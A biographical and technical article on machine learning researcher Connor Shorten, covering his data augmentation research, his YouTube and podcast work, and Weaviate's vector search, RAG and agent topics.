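# Connor Shorten: from deep learning research at Florida Atlantic University to Weaviate

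## Research on data augmentation at Florida Atlantic University, 2018–2023

Connor Shorten is a machine learning researcher best known for a widely cited 2019 survey of data augmentation, which means making extra training examples for a model by altering existing ones or generating new ones. As a student he also ran a YouTube channel, Henry AI Labs, and he started working for the database company Weaviate before he finished his doctorate.

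Shorten took his bachelor's (2018), master's (2019) and doctorate (2023) at Florida Atlantic University in Boca Raton. He defended his dissertation, *Data Augmentation in Deep Learning*, over Zoom on 1 May 2023. Taghi Khoshgoftaar was his adviser, chaired the committee and co-wrote all ten papers listed with the defence notice. The earliest is about photographs, and several later ones are about text and hospital records. Most of the ten deal with how to train a model when labelled examples (examples with the right answer attached) are scarce.

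### Overfitting and the 2019 image survey

A neural network learns by adjusting its internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers match the labels on its training examples. With few examples and many adjustable numbers, it can match the labels by something close to memorisation and then do worse on new data, which is called overfitting. To detect overfitting, researchers hold some examples back and plot the error on both sets after each pass through the training data. When a network overfits, both errors fall at first, then the error on the held-back examples rises while the training error keeps falling.

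Several remedies for overfitting work on the network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training so that the network can't rely on a few of them. Transfer learning starts from a network already trained on a large dataset. Shorten and Khoshgoftaar (2019) reviewed these methods in *A survey on Image Data Augmentation for Deep Learning*, then turned to the training set itself, assuming that it holds more information than ordinary training extracts. They were particularly concerned with medical images, which are hard to collect and label because diseases can be rare, patients have a right to privacy, scans are expensive, and only medical experts can do the labeling.

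Shorten and Khoshgoftaar sorted the methods into two groups. Data warping alters an existing image but keeps its label. Examples include flips, rotations, crops, colour shifts and blanking out a random patch. Oversampling adds new examples to the dataset, for instance by averaging two photographs or by having a second network generate images from scratch. The groups overlap, as they acknowledge, because a generated image can also be cropped.

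Probably the most useful idea in the survey is the "safety" of an augmentation, meaning how likely it is to leave the correct label unchanged. Flipping or rotating a photograph is generally safe for telling cats from dogs, but not for reading handwritten digits. A tilt of up to about 20 degrees may help a network read digits, but half a turn makes a 6 into a 9, and the network then trains on a wrong label. Blanking out a random patch can also remove the top of an 8, leaving something that looks like a 6. Colour shifts can be unsafe when the task is to judge whether a picture is upsetting, because the network may no longer be able to tell red blood from green paint.

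Shorten and Khoshgoftaar argue that every image operation changes the correct label at some strength, so no single recipe suits all datasets. In principle, one could adjust the labels to match, for example by marking an ambiguous digit as half 6 and half 9, and the network might learn from this when to make less confident predictions. But working out such labels for every altered image takes a great deal of computation. In practice, somebody who understands the task has to check the altered images.

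### What 2,048 variants of one photograph are worth

AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest, is the survey's main historical example, and the arithmetic behind it is worth doing. Its makers, Krizhevsky and colleagues, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, had 1.2 million training photographs and a network with 60 million adjustable numbers. They reduced each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and trained on randomly placed squares of 224 by 224 pixels cut from it. The window has 32 pixels of play across and 32 down, and each crop has a mirror image, so they counted 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 variants of each photograph. (Strictly, a window with 32 pixels of play has 33 positions each way, which would give 2,178.)

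These 2,048 images are far less varied than 2,048 new photographs would be. Every crop of a given picture contains the same central block of 192 by 192 pixels, about 73% of the crop's area, and neighbouring crops differ only by a row or column at the edge. The dog, its pose and the light stay the same. Krizhevsky and colleagues acknowledged that the resulting examples were highly interdependent. A network can learn from them that an object's exact position in the frame and the direction it faces don't matter, but not what other dogs look like. Even so, without the crops and mirror images, the network overfitted so much that Krizhevsky and colleagues would have had to use a far smaller one.

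Shorten and Khoshgoftaar's survey describes AlexNet's augmentation slightly inaccurately. It attributes the 2,048-fold increase in training images to crops, flips and colour changes together, and credits all three with lowering the error rate by over 1%. In the original paper, the increase comes from crops and mirror images alone, and the gain of just over one percentage point comes from the colour changes alone. Someone who knew AlexNet only through the survey would therefore underrate cropping. The survey does report another experiment that shows the value of cropping. Taylor and Nitschke tested six augmentations one at a time on 8,421 images from the Caltech101 dataset. Cropping raised accuracy from 48.1% to 62.0%, while none of the other five, which included flips, rotations and three kinds of colour or edge change, exceeded 50.8%.

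Combining crops, flips, colour shifts and erasures quickly produces an enormous dataset. According to the survey, this can make overfitting worse when there is very little original data, because the network sees the same few objects over and over.

### Making new examples

One strange method in the survey averages two photographs pixel by pixel and gives the blend the label of the first. The result looks like a double exposure, yet on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, the method reduced the error rate from 8.22% to 6.93%. With the training set cut to 1,000 pictures, it reduced the error rate from 43.1% to 31.0%. Shorten and Khoshgoftaar admit that the gain is hard to explain. They guess that the blends give the network more examples of lines and edges to learn from, but say this still needs testing.

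New examples can also come from inside a network. The network turns an image into a much shorter list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar images get similar embeddings. Texts can have embeddings too. An older method called SMOTE, which its inventors used mainly on tables of figures, takes one list x, finds a close neighbour y, and places a new example on the line between them, at x + t(y − x) with t between 0 and 1. Researchers have since done the same with the embeddings of images, but nobody can look at an embedding and see whether the label still fits. The survey also cites Wong and colleagues, who found that altering the images themselves works better wherever it is possible.

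The survey covers generative adversarial networks (GANs) at length. A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. One generates images, the other classifies images as real or generated, and the first improves by producing images that the second misclassifies as real. For a medical result, Shorten and Khoshgoftaar cite *GAN-based Synthetic Medical Image Augmentation for increased CNN Performance* (2018), in which Frid-Adar and colleagues generated artificial CT images of liver lesions and added them to the training set of a network that classifies such lesions. With ordinary augmentation, the classifier had a sensitivity of 78.6% (the share of cases of a lesion type that it recognised) and a specificity of 88.4% (the share of other cases that it correctly ruled out). With the generated images, sensitivity rose to 85.7% and specificity to 92.4%.

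Misses and false alarms each fell by about a third compared with a classifier already trained on flipped and rotated images, which is more impressive than the same improvement over no augmentation. The result covers only one kind of lesion image and one classifier. The survey compiles other people's experiments, and its percentages come from different networks and datasets, so they can't be used to tell which method works best.

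Later surveys have tried to fill gaps of this kind. In *Image Data Augmentation Approaches*, Kumar, Brennan and colleagues (2024) proposed a new classification of the methods and gathered results for classifying images, locating objects in them, and marking which pixels belong to what. Shorten and Khoshgoftaar had concentrated on the first task and said that the methods could extend to the other two. *A Comprehensive Survey on Data Augmentation* (2024) makes the more basic criticism that existing surveys each cover one kind of data, and that most of them sort the methods by features peculiar to that kind, so they can't capture what augmentation does in general. Its journal version, from 2026, applies a single scheme to five kinds of data. The criticism is fair to make of the division into warping and oversampling, at least as Shorten and Khoshgoftaar present it, since most of their examples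 make sense only for images. The idea of safety is easier to apply to other kinds of data, and Shorten soon tried it on language.

### From pictures to words

Shorten began with his 129-page master's thesis, *An Exploration into Synthetic Data and Generative Aversarial Networks* (2019; the misspelling is in the university library's record). It opens with a survey of image augmentation, which led him to generative adversarial networks (GANs). He then proposed four experiments. In one, he used GAN-generated images to pre-train a classifier before training it on real data, and he reported that this worked. The other three dealt with refining the information a GAN starts from, transferring a GAN trained on a large dataset to a small one, and automating the design of the networks.

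Two years later, Shorten, Khoshgoftaar and Borko Furht, who also sat on Shorten's doctoral committee, asked in *Text Data Augmentation for Deep Learning* (2021) whether the same approach could work for text. Labelled data is at least as scarce for text. One team they mention needed 23 hours to write 124 question-and-answer pairs about COVID-19, and another employed 28 undergraduates to help refine a set of 5,400 one-line summaries of machine learning papers.

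Their main finding is that safe changes, which leave the correct label intact, are much harder to find for text than for images. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after someone rotates it, shifts it sideways or makes it redder, and many similar changes are easy to think of. But deleting "not" from "the film was not good" makes a negative review positive, and changing one figure in a medical note may change the correct label. Safe changes to images are also easier to combine, which gives more variety, and variety accounts for a good part of augmentation's success with images.

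Existing methods for text fall into two families. Some follow rules or use a fixed data structure, for example to swap a word for a synonym. Others use a second neural network, as in back-translation, which translates a sentence into another language and back to try to get a paraphrase. Shorten and colleagues were also interested in changes that deliberately reverse the label. Adding a negation and flipping the label to match shows a model which words the label depends on. In one study they cite, Liu and colleagues generated such "what if" replacements to train an English-to-French translation system, and its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 26.0 to 28.92.

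Shorten and colleagues worry that these augmentations may not teach a model much about meaning. They retell a thought experiment by Bender and Koller in which an octopus taps the cable between two stranded islanders and learns to imitate their messages. It can pass for either of them until one meets a bear and asks for help, which the octopus can't give because it has learned the form of the language without the meaning. Shorten and colleagues concede that many of the augmentations they describe, including synonym swaps, help a model only with form.

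Shorten and his colleagues seem to have been most interested in language models, neural networks trained to predict text, which can then answer questions and follow instructions. Training them needs no human labels, because a program hides a word in an existing sentence and the model has to guess it. OpenAI's GPT-3 was then the prominent example, and they described how researchers could prompt such models to write new training examples. They also suggested that people might one day use labelled datasets only to test models, not to train them. This was a bold suggestion for a survey of ways to extend labelled training sets, and it helps explain where Shorten's research went next.

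### The experiments in the dissertation

The 161-page dissertation, *Data Augmentation in Deep Learning*, covers augmentation for images and text, including the promise Shorten saw in generating data with models such as ChatGPT. It then describes three sets of his own experiments.

The first set stays with images. Ordinary augmentation gives a network an original picture and an altered copy with the same label, but the network may still treat the two quite differently. Shorten and Khoshgoftaar (2022), in *An Exploration of Consistency Learning with Data Augmentation*, therefore added a penalty for the difference. In its general form the quantity that training tries to minimise becomes

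$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda \, d\big(f(x), f(x')\big)$$

where the first term measures wrong answers, f(x) and f(x′) are the network's internal representations of the original and the altered picture, d is the distance between them, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. There is a catch. A network can bring the distance to zero by giving every picture the same representation, which makes it perfectly consistent and useless. Researchers call this representation collapse. Shorten and Khoshgoftaar compared ways of preventing it, such as applying the penalty at a middle layer of the network, or blocking the training signal from passing through one of the two copies.

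On CIFAR-10, their networks beat the version without the penalty by 1.7 percentage points on the original test pictures, a respectable gain for this dataset. Blanking out random patches, one of the better methods in the 2019 survey, had cut the error rate by 0.86 points, but with a different network and a lower starting error, so the comparison is rough. Shorten and Khoshgoftaar found it more interesting that the penalty sharply reduced the gap between how the network treated clean and corrupted pictures, on a measure they had devised for the purpose. This result is related to a second use of augmentation in Shorten's dissertation, altering the test pictures instead of the training pictures. His example is testing a stop-sign detector on photographs altered to look wintry, to see whether it still finds the signs.

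Shorten's second set of experiments used text instead of images. In *KerasBERT*, Shorten and Khoshgoftaar (2021) trained language models on the documentation for Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks. The text came from the library's function reference pages, developer guides and worked code examples. BERT, the model in the paper's name, learns by filling in blanks. *End-to-end Masked Language Modeling with BERT* (Singh, 2020), one of those Keras code examples, illustrates the method by hiding the word "movie" in "I have watched this movie and it was awesome" and having the model predict it from the words around it. The hidden words serve as the labels, so this stage of training avoids the labelling problem that had occupied Shorten since 2019. He and Khoshgoftaar returned to the subject in a 2022 book chapter on language models as an aid to programming with Keras.

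The third set used hospital data. In *Exploring Language-Interfaced Fine-Tuning for COVID-19 Patient Survival Classification*, Shorten, Cardenas and colleagues (2022) used the demographic details and medical histories of 5,371 COVID-19 patients to predict who would survive. They followed a method from Dinh, Zeng and colleagues (2022) that turns each row of a table into plain English sentences and then fine-tunes a language model on them, which means training it further on the new task. Shorten and colleagues tried five ways of wording the sentences.

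Because 86% of the patients survived, a model could be right 86% of the time by predicting survival for everyone, without distinguishing between patients. Accuracy was therefore a poor guide, so the team also reported the F-score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of flagged patients that the model flags correctly, and recall R is the share of patients it should flag that it does flag.

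| Model | Form of the input | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Table | 0.23 |
| Fine-tuned language model | Sentences | 0.21 |
| Random forest (a vote among many decision trees) | Table | 0.15 |

Shorten and colleagues took this as a sign that the conversion to text works. The language model did come close to the network that read the table directly, but all three scores are very low. If the F-score refers to finding the patients who died, as figures this small imply, and if deaths were as common in the test set as in the full dataset, flagging patients by coin toss would score about 0.22 and flagging every patient about 0.25. In that case, none of the models had learned much that a doctor could use, and a difference of 0.02 between two of them means little. The experiment shows that the method runs on real hospital records but is weak evidence that it predicts anything.

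*Revisiting the MIMIC-IV Benchmark* (2025), by other researchers, describes a similar test on intensive care records, using six fine-tuned language models and a template that writes out each patient's data as text. The written-out records are long and the fine-tuned models could process only a limited amount of text, so the cut-off sometimes removed relevant information, including details of medication and procedures. Tables are much less prone to this problem.

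Shorten and colleagues accepted a slightly lower score to use text as input, for two reasons. A language model has already learned from other writing, which matters when a hospital has data on only a few thousand patients. It can also read additional text that a program retrieves for it, an approach they called retrieval-augmented learning.

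## Henry AI Labs and Machine Learning Street Talk

Shorten used his YouTube channel, Henry AI Labs, to explain other people's research. It was running by 29 January 2020, when the blog post *7 Essential AI YouTube Channels* (2020) listed it third. The post calls the host "Henry", presumably after the channel.

According to the post, about 100 new machine learning papers came out each day, or one every 15 minutes, which explains the demand for summaries. Shorten covered natural language processing (getting computers to handle text), reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), generative adversarial networks (the subject of his master's thesis), and weakly supervised learning (training on cheap, unreliable labels). He picked new papers from labs at companies such as Google and Facebook and gave an overview of each topic and its uses, so that viewers didn't have to work through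 the papers themselves.

Unlike Shorten, Yannic Kilcher, whose channel is also on the list, took one paper at a time and went through it paragraph by paragraph, writing on the screen as he talked. The post's author felt as if they had read the paper three times. Overviews like Shorten's let a viewer keep up with many more papers, but the viewer has to trust the presenter on the details.

### Three YouTubers and an algorithm that sets its own tasks

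On 24 April 2020, Shorten, Kilcher and Tim Scarfe, who ran the channel Machine Learning Dojo, released the first episode of a joint show they planned to make weekly. The notes to Machine Learning Street Talk's *Exploring Open-Ended Algorithms* (2020) introduce them as "Three YouTubers". They had four guests, including Keith Duggar, who later became a regular host.

The subject was POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, from the research laboratory of the taxi company Uber. Researchers normally choose a problem and then look for a way to solve it. Clune and Stanley (2019), in *POET*, wanted an algorithm that would generate the problems too, and so produce its own training data without limit. POET begins with a simulated two-legged walker on easy ground and repeats three steps:

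1. It trains each walker on its own obstacle course.
2. It makes altered copies of the courses, for example with wider gaps or higher stumps, and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the existing walkers.
3. It tries the walkers on each other's courses, and where a newcomer does better than the resident, the newcomer takes over.

One walker shows why the third step helps. It had learned to cross flat ground by dragging a knee, which worked well enough that further training there didn't improve it much. A copy that moved to a course with stumps had to learn to stand up, and when it returned to the flat course, it beat the original. Few people would think of using stumps to teach a robot to walk on flat ground. According to the episode's notes, the best order of lessons may be counter-intuitive, so it can be better to let the machine find it.

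The larger hope was that such algorithms might lead to general intelligence, since evolution produced human beings without aiming to. An article from UBC Computer Science (2021) attributes this hope to Clune, among others. The analogy is only suggestive, because evolution had billions of years and a whole planet, while POET generated only obstacle courses for the same kind of walker. In *Enhanced POET*, Clune and Stanley (2020) tried to loosen this limit with more diverse courses, and added a way to measure whether the algorithm was still making progress. The hosts discussed the enhanced version 12 days before Uber published its own article about it. Shorten had also made a video on POET for Henry AI Labs, and Kilcher had made two, one for each version.

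### Learning from images without labels

Aravind Srinivas, who had led the work on a method called CURL with Michael Laskin, was the guest on the second episode, on 2 May. CURL is meant to speed up reinforcement learning from images. A program that learns a video game from the screen has to learn both to see and to act, with only the score as feedback, so it usually learns much more slowly than one that is given the positions and speeds of the objects directly.

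CURL adds a second exercise that needs neither scores nor labels. It takes two random crops of the same image and trains the network to give them similar embeddings, while keeping them apart from the embeddings of other images. Training minimises

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,\,k_+)}}{e^{s(q,\,k_+)} + \sum_i e^{s(q,\,k_i)}}$$

where q is the embedding of one crop, k₊ that of the other crop of the same image, the kᵢ are crops of other images, and s is a similarity score. L is small only if the matching pair scores well above all the mismatched ones. AlexNet's makers had relied on the same random cropping, so this was close to Shorten's research.

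According to the notes from Machine Learning Street Talk, CURL was the first image-based method to nearly match methods that receive the positions directly. They also describe it as a huge step towards using reinforcement learning in the real world, which slightly overstates results on Atari games and simulated robots.

On 19 May 2020 the three hosts released their reactions to a keynote on energy-based models by Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Such a model takes two things, such as the first half of a video and a possible second half, and gives them a number called the energy, which should be low if they belong together. A network trained only on pairs that belong together can give every pair a low energy. This is a form of representation collapse, the problem in Shorten's later consistency experiments. One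 remedy is to raise the energy of mismatched pairs, which is what CURL's formula does with similarity scores. Shorten and his co-hosts cheerfully admitted in the notes that they hadn't heard of energy-based models before.

They released two more episodes on the same day. In one, the three discussed T5, a Google language model that treats every task as turning one piece of text into another, and asked listeners whether the conversation was too technical. The other was an interview with Jonathan Frankle about finding small networks within large ones that can learn just as well as the full network. The first seven episodes came out over 31 days and ran for about 12 hours in total, according to the running times Machine Learning Street Talk lists.

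### Bengio and Valpola on deliberate thought

Yoshua Bengio gave the other half of the ICLR keynote. The hosts' discussion of it, released on 22 May, lasts more than two and a half hours. Bengio began with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow, deliberate and easier to put into words. Neural networks were already good at System 1 tasks, such as recognising a face. Bengio asked what assumptions researchers should build into them to make them good at System 2 tasks.

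His main proposal concerns the form of the knowledge. A person may know about thousands of things, but a sentence such as "the road is icy, so the car may skid" connects only two or three of them. In mathematical terms, the joint probability of all the variables breaks up into many small factors:

$$P(s_1, \dots, s_n) \propto \prod_j f_j(s_{A_j})$$

where each set Aⱼ contains only a few of the n variables. Bengio calls this a sparse factor graph, and he links it to consciousness because conscious attention also picks out a few things at a time. (This is a claim about how a mind selects information, and leaves open whether a machine could feel anything.) If knowledge comes in small pieces, then a change in the world, such as fitting winter tyres, should require a change to one or two pieces and leave the rest alone. It should also be easier to recombine the pieces. Somebody who knows what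 "purple" and "giraffe" mean can recognise a purple giraffe without having seen one, and neural networks were often bad at this.

Shorten introduced the talk in under two minutes. The hosts then spent about 25 minutes on the difference between knowledge people can put into words and knowledge they can't, a passage marked in the notes as one not to miss. They spent another 17 minutes comparing Bengio's programme with symbolic AI, the older approach in which programmers write facts and rules by hand.

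Three days later they interviewed Harri Valpola, the founder of Curious AI, who had a practical use for System 2. He wanted to control industrial processes such as paper mills and sewage treatment by planning. The program first learns a model of the plant from past data, then searches for the sequence of actions with the best predicted result. But the search tends to find the model's errors, and a more thorough search can make this worse. If the model wrongly predicts excellent paper when a certain valve is wide open, because nobody had ever opened it that far, the search will choose to open the valve.

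Valpola and his collaborators dealt with this by penalising unfamiliar plans. They trained a second network, a denoising autoencoder, to remove random noise from records of the plant's past operation. It changes a familiar sequence very little and an unfamiliar one a lot, so the size of the change serves as a warning. In simplified form, the planner maximises

$$R(x) - \alpha \, \lVert g(x) - x \rVert^2$$

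where x is the planned sequence of actions and readings, R(x) its predicted reward, g(x) the sequence after denoising, and α the weight of the penalty. The price is caution. A planner that stays close to past practice is less likely to wreck the plant, and also less likely to discover a better way of running it.

This episode's timings show most clearly how the hosts divided the work. Scarfe explained why planning with a learned model is hard, Shorten surveyed other papers on the subject in about two minutes, and Kilcher spent 12 minutes on Valpola's paper. So Shorten and Kilcher played much the same roles on the show as on their own channels. Shorten's survey probably included *World Models*, *MuZero* and *GameGAN*, which are among the papers linked in the notes.

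### GPT-3 and Shorten's last episodes

The episode of 6 June was about GPT-3, which was then new and had 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Shorten opened with just over two minutes on ZeRO, a set of techniques from Microsoft for training networks too large for one processor. In ordinary parallel training, every processor keeps a copy of the parameters and the other values needed for training. ZeRO divides some of this data among the processors.

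According to the show notes, OpenAI trained GPT-3 with the help of ZeRO-2 and DeepSpeed, the Microsoft software that contains it. OpenAI's paper mentions neither and describes splitting the network across processors, both within layers and between them. ZeRO-2 alone could not have been enough, because it leaves a full copy of the parameters on every processor. At two bytes each, GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes, and the processors OpenAI used held at most 32. The notes are unsigned, so the mistake may not be Shorten's.

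They are more careful about the paper's title, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. "Few-shot learning" had usually meant adjusting a network with a handful of labelled examples. With GPT-3, the user puts the examples into the prompt and the parameters don't change. The examples and the new question had to fit into 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a user who wanted GPT-3 to classify restaurant reviews could include only a limited number of example reviews.

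On 24 June, Shorten, Scarfe and Kilcher interviewed Marie-Anne Lachaux, Baptiste Roziere and Guillaume Lample of Facebook, who had trained a network to translate between the programming languages C++, Java and Python. Few programs exist in matching versions in two languages, so the researchers used separate collections of code in each language. Part of the network's success came from tokens that the languages share, such as "if" and "return", which help it match similar code across languages. This is the explanation in the show notes, but Lachaux and colleagues also used back-translation, training the network to recover a Python function from the network's own rough C++ translation. They tested the network on 852 functions by running its translations and checking the output, since a correct translation can look quite different from the reference. Kilcher's own video on the paper already had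 more than 120,000 views.

This seems to have been Shorten's last regular appearance, two months to the day after the first. His name appears in the notes for eight episodes. He may have taken part in others around then, such as the one on François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence*, where the notes don't list the hosts. From 7 September, the hosts in the listings of Machine Learning Street Talk (2020) are Scarfe, Duggar, Kilcher and a few others. The notes don't include a reason for the change. According to a more recent description of the show, Scarfe runs it and Duggar appears regularly.

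In the later notes, "Connor" refers to other people. Connor Leahy, a founder of the research group EleutherAI, came on in November 2020 to discuss AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. He argued that AI will go wrong by default and compared it to climate change, but with harder problems and a shorter deadline. He returned several times that winter. Connor Tann, a physicist and data scientist, joined in January 2021 to talk about Bayesian statistics. The notes contain no statement by Shorten about AI risk comparable to Leahy's. He came closest in the GPT-3 episode, in which the hosts discussed the model's bias, its ability to write news articles, and whether it could reason or had mostly memorised its training text. The notes don't record who argued what.

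## Joining Weaviate and hosting its podcast, from 2022

Weaviate is a Dutch company that makes an open-source database of the same name. Bob van Luijt and Etienne Dilocker founded it in 2019 as SeMI Technologies. Finextra describes it as a spin-out of ING Labs, part of the Dutch bank ING, and reports that it raised $16 million in a Series A round. Anyone can run the database on their own machines, and the company also sells a hosted version. In January 2023 the company took the name of its product because, according to CIO Influence's *SeMI Technologies Becomes Weaviate*, the database had become better known than the company. By 2025 it had about 65 staff, according to Weaviate's *Our People*.

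### Searching by meaning

Weaviate is a vector database. It stores an embedding for each record and can find the records whose embeddings are closest to that of a question, whereas an ordinary keyword search finds records that contain the query's words. In early 2023 Shorten showed how this works in a post for Weaviate's blog, using the company's podcast, which he hosts, as the data. He transcribed the episodes with Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, and corrected mistakes by hand, such as "Bird Topic" for BERTopic, software the guest had written. Then he loaded the transcripts into the database as short clips.

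A listener might ask, "What happens if a server dies?" In one clip, Weaviate engineer Parker Duckworth explains how the company worked towards replication, which means keeping copies of the data on several machines. The passage Shorten quotes contains neither "server" nor "dies", so a keyword search for those words would miss it. With made-up embeddings, the question might be (0.9, 0.1), Duckworth's clip (0.8, 0.3) and an unrelated clip (0.2, 0.9). Duckworth's clip is 0.22 away from the question and the other is 1.06 away, so the database returns Duckworth's. Real embeddings are much longer. The small model Shorten mentions in the post produces 384 numbers for each text.

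In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program then puts the clip and the question into a prompt, and a language model writes an answer based on the clip. ChatGPT's training text could not have covered Weaviate's replication feature, because the text ended in 2021 and the feature came out in December 2022. Weaviate released a module for this kind of generation in February 2023, and van Luijt came on the podcast to present it.

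The embedding model can also go out of date. Shorten's example is ref2vec, a Weaviate feature that was absent from the embedding model's training data. A search may miss a good explanation of ref2vec even when the database contains one, so the language model never receives it. He was interested in retraining embedding models on new material as it arrived, and in whether that works better than using a general model without retraining.

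### From YouTube to Weaviate

Shorten came to text search through images. Sentence-BERT, a model by Nils Reimers, learns embeddings of sentences much as CURL learns embeddings of images. In the notes to his interview with Reimers, Shorten writes that this idea inspired him to work in the field. Weaviate (2023) published the notes along with others from the podcast's first year or so.

Shorten became a Weaviate employee at some point between March 2022 and early February 2023, after he had started hosting its podcast. Weaviate's January 2022 newsletter links to the fifth episode and to the Henry AI Labs newsletter, which was covering Weaviate's software. The podcast notes of 28 February introduce him as "Connor Shorten from Henry AI Labs", and those of 15 March refer listeners to a "recap from Henry AI". By June, the company's newsletters called him simply "Connor". One links to his article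 on the database's speed tests, and another to his talk on vector search for data scientists. This suggests that he was a colleague, but it doesn't prove that Weaviate employed him.

Shorten had joined Weaviate by the time he wrote the podcast-search post, in which he refers to the time "since joining Weaviate." He counts 34 published episodes in the post, so it probably dates from between 25 January and 7 February 2023. The Vector Podcast, run by the search specialist Dmitry Kan, introduced him as a PhD researcher and the founder of Henry AI Labs in December 2021, and as a research scientist at Weaviate in March 2023.

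His early writing for the company was closely related to his university research. Shorten (2022) explained Spider, a method for training a text-search model without human labels. Spider performed nearly as well as models trained on labelled data when tested on unfamiliar kinds of text, and needed only 128 labelled examples to adapt to a particular collection. According to Weaviate's newsletter, he was also presenting the AI news on the company's live programme by about November.

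Another idea in the podcast-search post follows directly from data augmentation. To test a search system, somebody has to write queries and mark which documents it should return, and the Weaviate users Shorten had spoken to did this by hand for a small set. He suggested asking a language model to write a query for each document instead, which makes that document the right answer by construction. As a rough check that the label fits, a filter can run each query and discard it if the search doesn't return the document. But if the same search system does the filtering, hard queries are the most likely to be discarded, and the test becomes too easy.

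### A podcast that the company publishes

Weaviate publishes the podcast, and its own product is often the subject. Of the 26 episodes listed from February 2022 to February 2023, at least eight had a Weaviate founder or employee as a guest, and several more were about software that works with the database. The episode notes are full of praise for nearly everybody, and they can contain careless errors. In the notes to a 2024 episode on Tutor CoPilot, an AI assistant for tutors, the numbers of tutors and students in the trial are reversed. The trial had 900 tutors and 1,800 students.

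Shorten thinks an interview has a built-in check that a blog post lacks. He writes that if he made a wild claim about embedding models to Reimers, Reimers would refute it. This seems right for technical claims put to an independent expert. The check works less well when the guest is a colleague or a business partner and the claim is that Weaviate's latest release is good.

### How HNSW finds near neighbours

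The podcast was most technical when it covered how to find close embeddings quickly. In March 2022 Shorten interviewed Yury Malkov, who with Dmitry Yashunin invented HNSW, the most widely used method. Malkov had started in laser physics and came to the problem through computer vision and start-ups, according to the notes for his January interview with the Vector Podcast.

The only way to be certain of finding the closest embedding is to compare the question with every embedding in the database. For 10 million embeddings of 384 numbers each, this takes about 3.8 billion multiplications per question. HNSW stands for "hierarchical navigable small world". A small world is a network in which a few steps lead from any point to any other, like chains of acquaintances. Some small worlds are also navigable, which means that a search can find a short route using only the links from each point it reaches.

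HNSW links each embedding to some of its near neighbours and arranges the links in layers. Every point is in the bottom layer. A random draw decides how much higher each point goes, and with the usual settings

$$P(\text{a point reaches layer } k) = M^{-k}$$

where M is roughly the number of links per point. With a million points and M = 16, about 62,500 points reach the first layer above the bottom, 3,900 the second, 240 the third, 15 the fourth and one the fifth. Links in the upper layers are long because there are few points to link to. The search then goes as follows:

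1. It starts at a fixed point in the top layer and compares the question with that point's neighbours.
2. It moves to whichever neighbour is closest to the question, and repeats this until no neighbour is closer than the current point.
3. It drops to the layer below, starts from the same point, and does the same with shorter links.
4. In the bottom layer it keeps a list of the best candidates found so far, say 100, and follows the links of the closest one it hasn't yet explored. It stops when the closest unexplored candidate is further away than everything on the full list.

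The search is like driving to an address by motorway, then main road, then side street. It checks only a small fraction of the points. In practice, search time grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of points, so a database ten times larger takes only a little longer to search.

The drawback is that the search can miss some of the true nearest neighbours. One of them may be reachable only through a point that looks like a step in the wrong direction, and a search that keeps only the most promising candidates will skip that point. A longer candidate list makes this less likely but slows the search. Engineers measure accuracy as recall, the share of the true nearest neighbours that the search finds. At 95% recall, a search for the ten nearest clips misses about one of them every two searches. This hardly matters in a podcast search, because the eleventh-best clip is usually almost as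 good as the tenth, but it matters more when only one document contains the answer.

Filters make the problem harder. Suppose a shopper wants shoes like the ones in a photograph, but for under €50. Most of the near neighbours may be too expensive, and if the search ignores them, the remaining points may no longer link up. Liana Patel of Stanford came on the podcast in June 2024 to discuss ACORN, which looks at the neighbours of neighbours so that the search can reach a cheap pair through an expensive one. A week earlier, Josh Engels of MIT had presented a different structure designed for ranges such as prices and dates.

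### From search to agents

After ChatGPT came out, more of the podcast was about what a language model does with the documents it receives, and then about agents, programs in which a language model chooses its own next steps and uses other software to carry them out. One 2023 episode was about Gorilla, a language model from Berkeley that Shishir Patil, Tianjun Zhang and colleagues had trained to write calls to outside software. On their test, it did this better than GPT-4 and was less likely to make up functions. It could also read the current documentation before writing a call, which is RAG applied to function calling.

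Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Stroebl of Princeton came on the podcast in September 2024 to discuss *AI Agents That Matter*, their paper on the cost of agents. The paper compares elaborate programming agents with very simple ones, such as asking the same model again whenever its program fails the example tests. The simple agents were about as accurate, and one of the elaborate ones cost over 50 times as much as a simple one. Shorten agreed strongly. In Weaviate's published notes, he writes that researchers have "overfit" to accuracy at the expense of cost, and that even an amazing chatbot answer isn't worth much at $5. He uses "overfit" loosely, to mean that researchers chose the wrong target rather than that their agents do poorly on new data. An answer that costs $5 would be too expensive for a customer-service chatbot, but very cheap for a piece of research that would take a person a day.

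Two later episodes covered opposite sides of a dispute about structured output, which is answers in a fixed format, such as JSON, that other software can read. In November 2024 Zhi Rui Tam presented *Let Me Speak Freely?*, which found that language models reason worse when they have to answer in a strict format. Shorten's notes list three ways to get JSON: blocking every word that would break the format, "begging" for it in the prompt, or letting the model answer freely and converting the answer afterwards. Will Kurt, whose company makes software for the first method, published a rebuttal before he came on in April 2025. He reran some of the tests with better prompts and found that the strict format helped. Kurt had a commercial interest in this result, but his objection was reasonable, because a badly worded prompt can easily lower a score by itself.

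In May 2025 Shorten discussed reliability with the founders of two companies that sell tools for testing AI systems. One question in the notes is how a developer can know what went wrong when an agent makes more than 20 function calls. This is hard because even if each call is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, all 20 are right only about 67% of the time, and the mistake could be in any of them. Leonard Tang of Haize Labs proposed having several weaker models check a stronger one. According to the notes, his software beat the leading models by 10–20% at much lower cost, though this is a vendor's figure for its own product.

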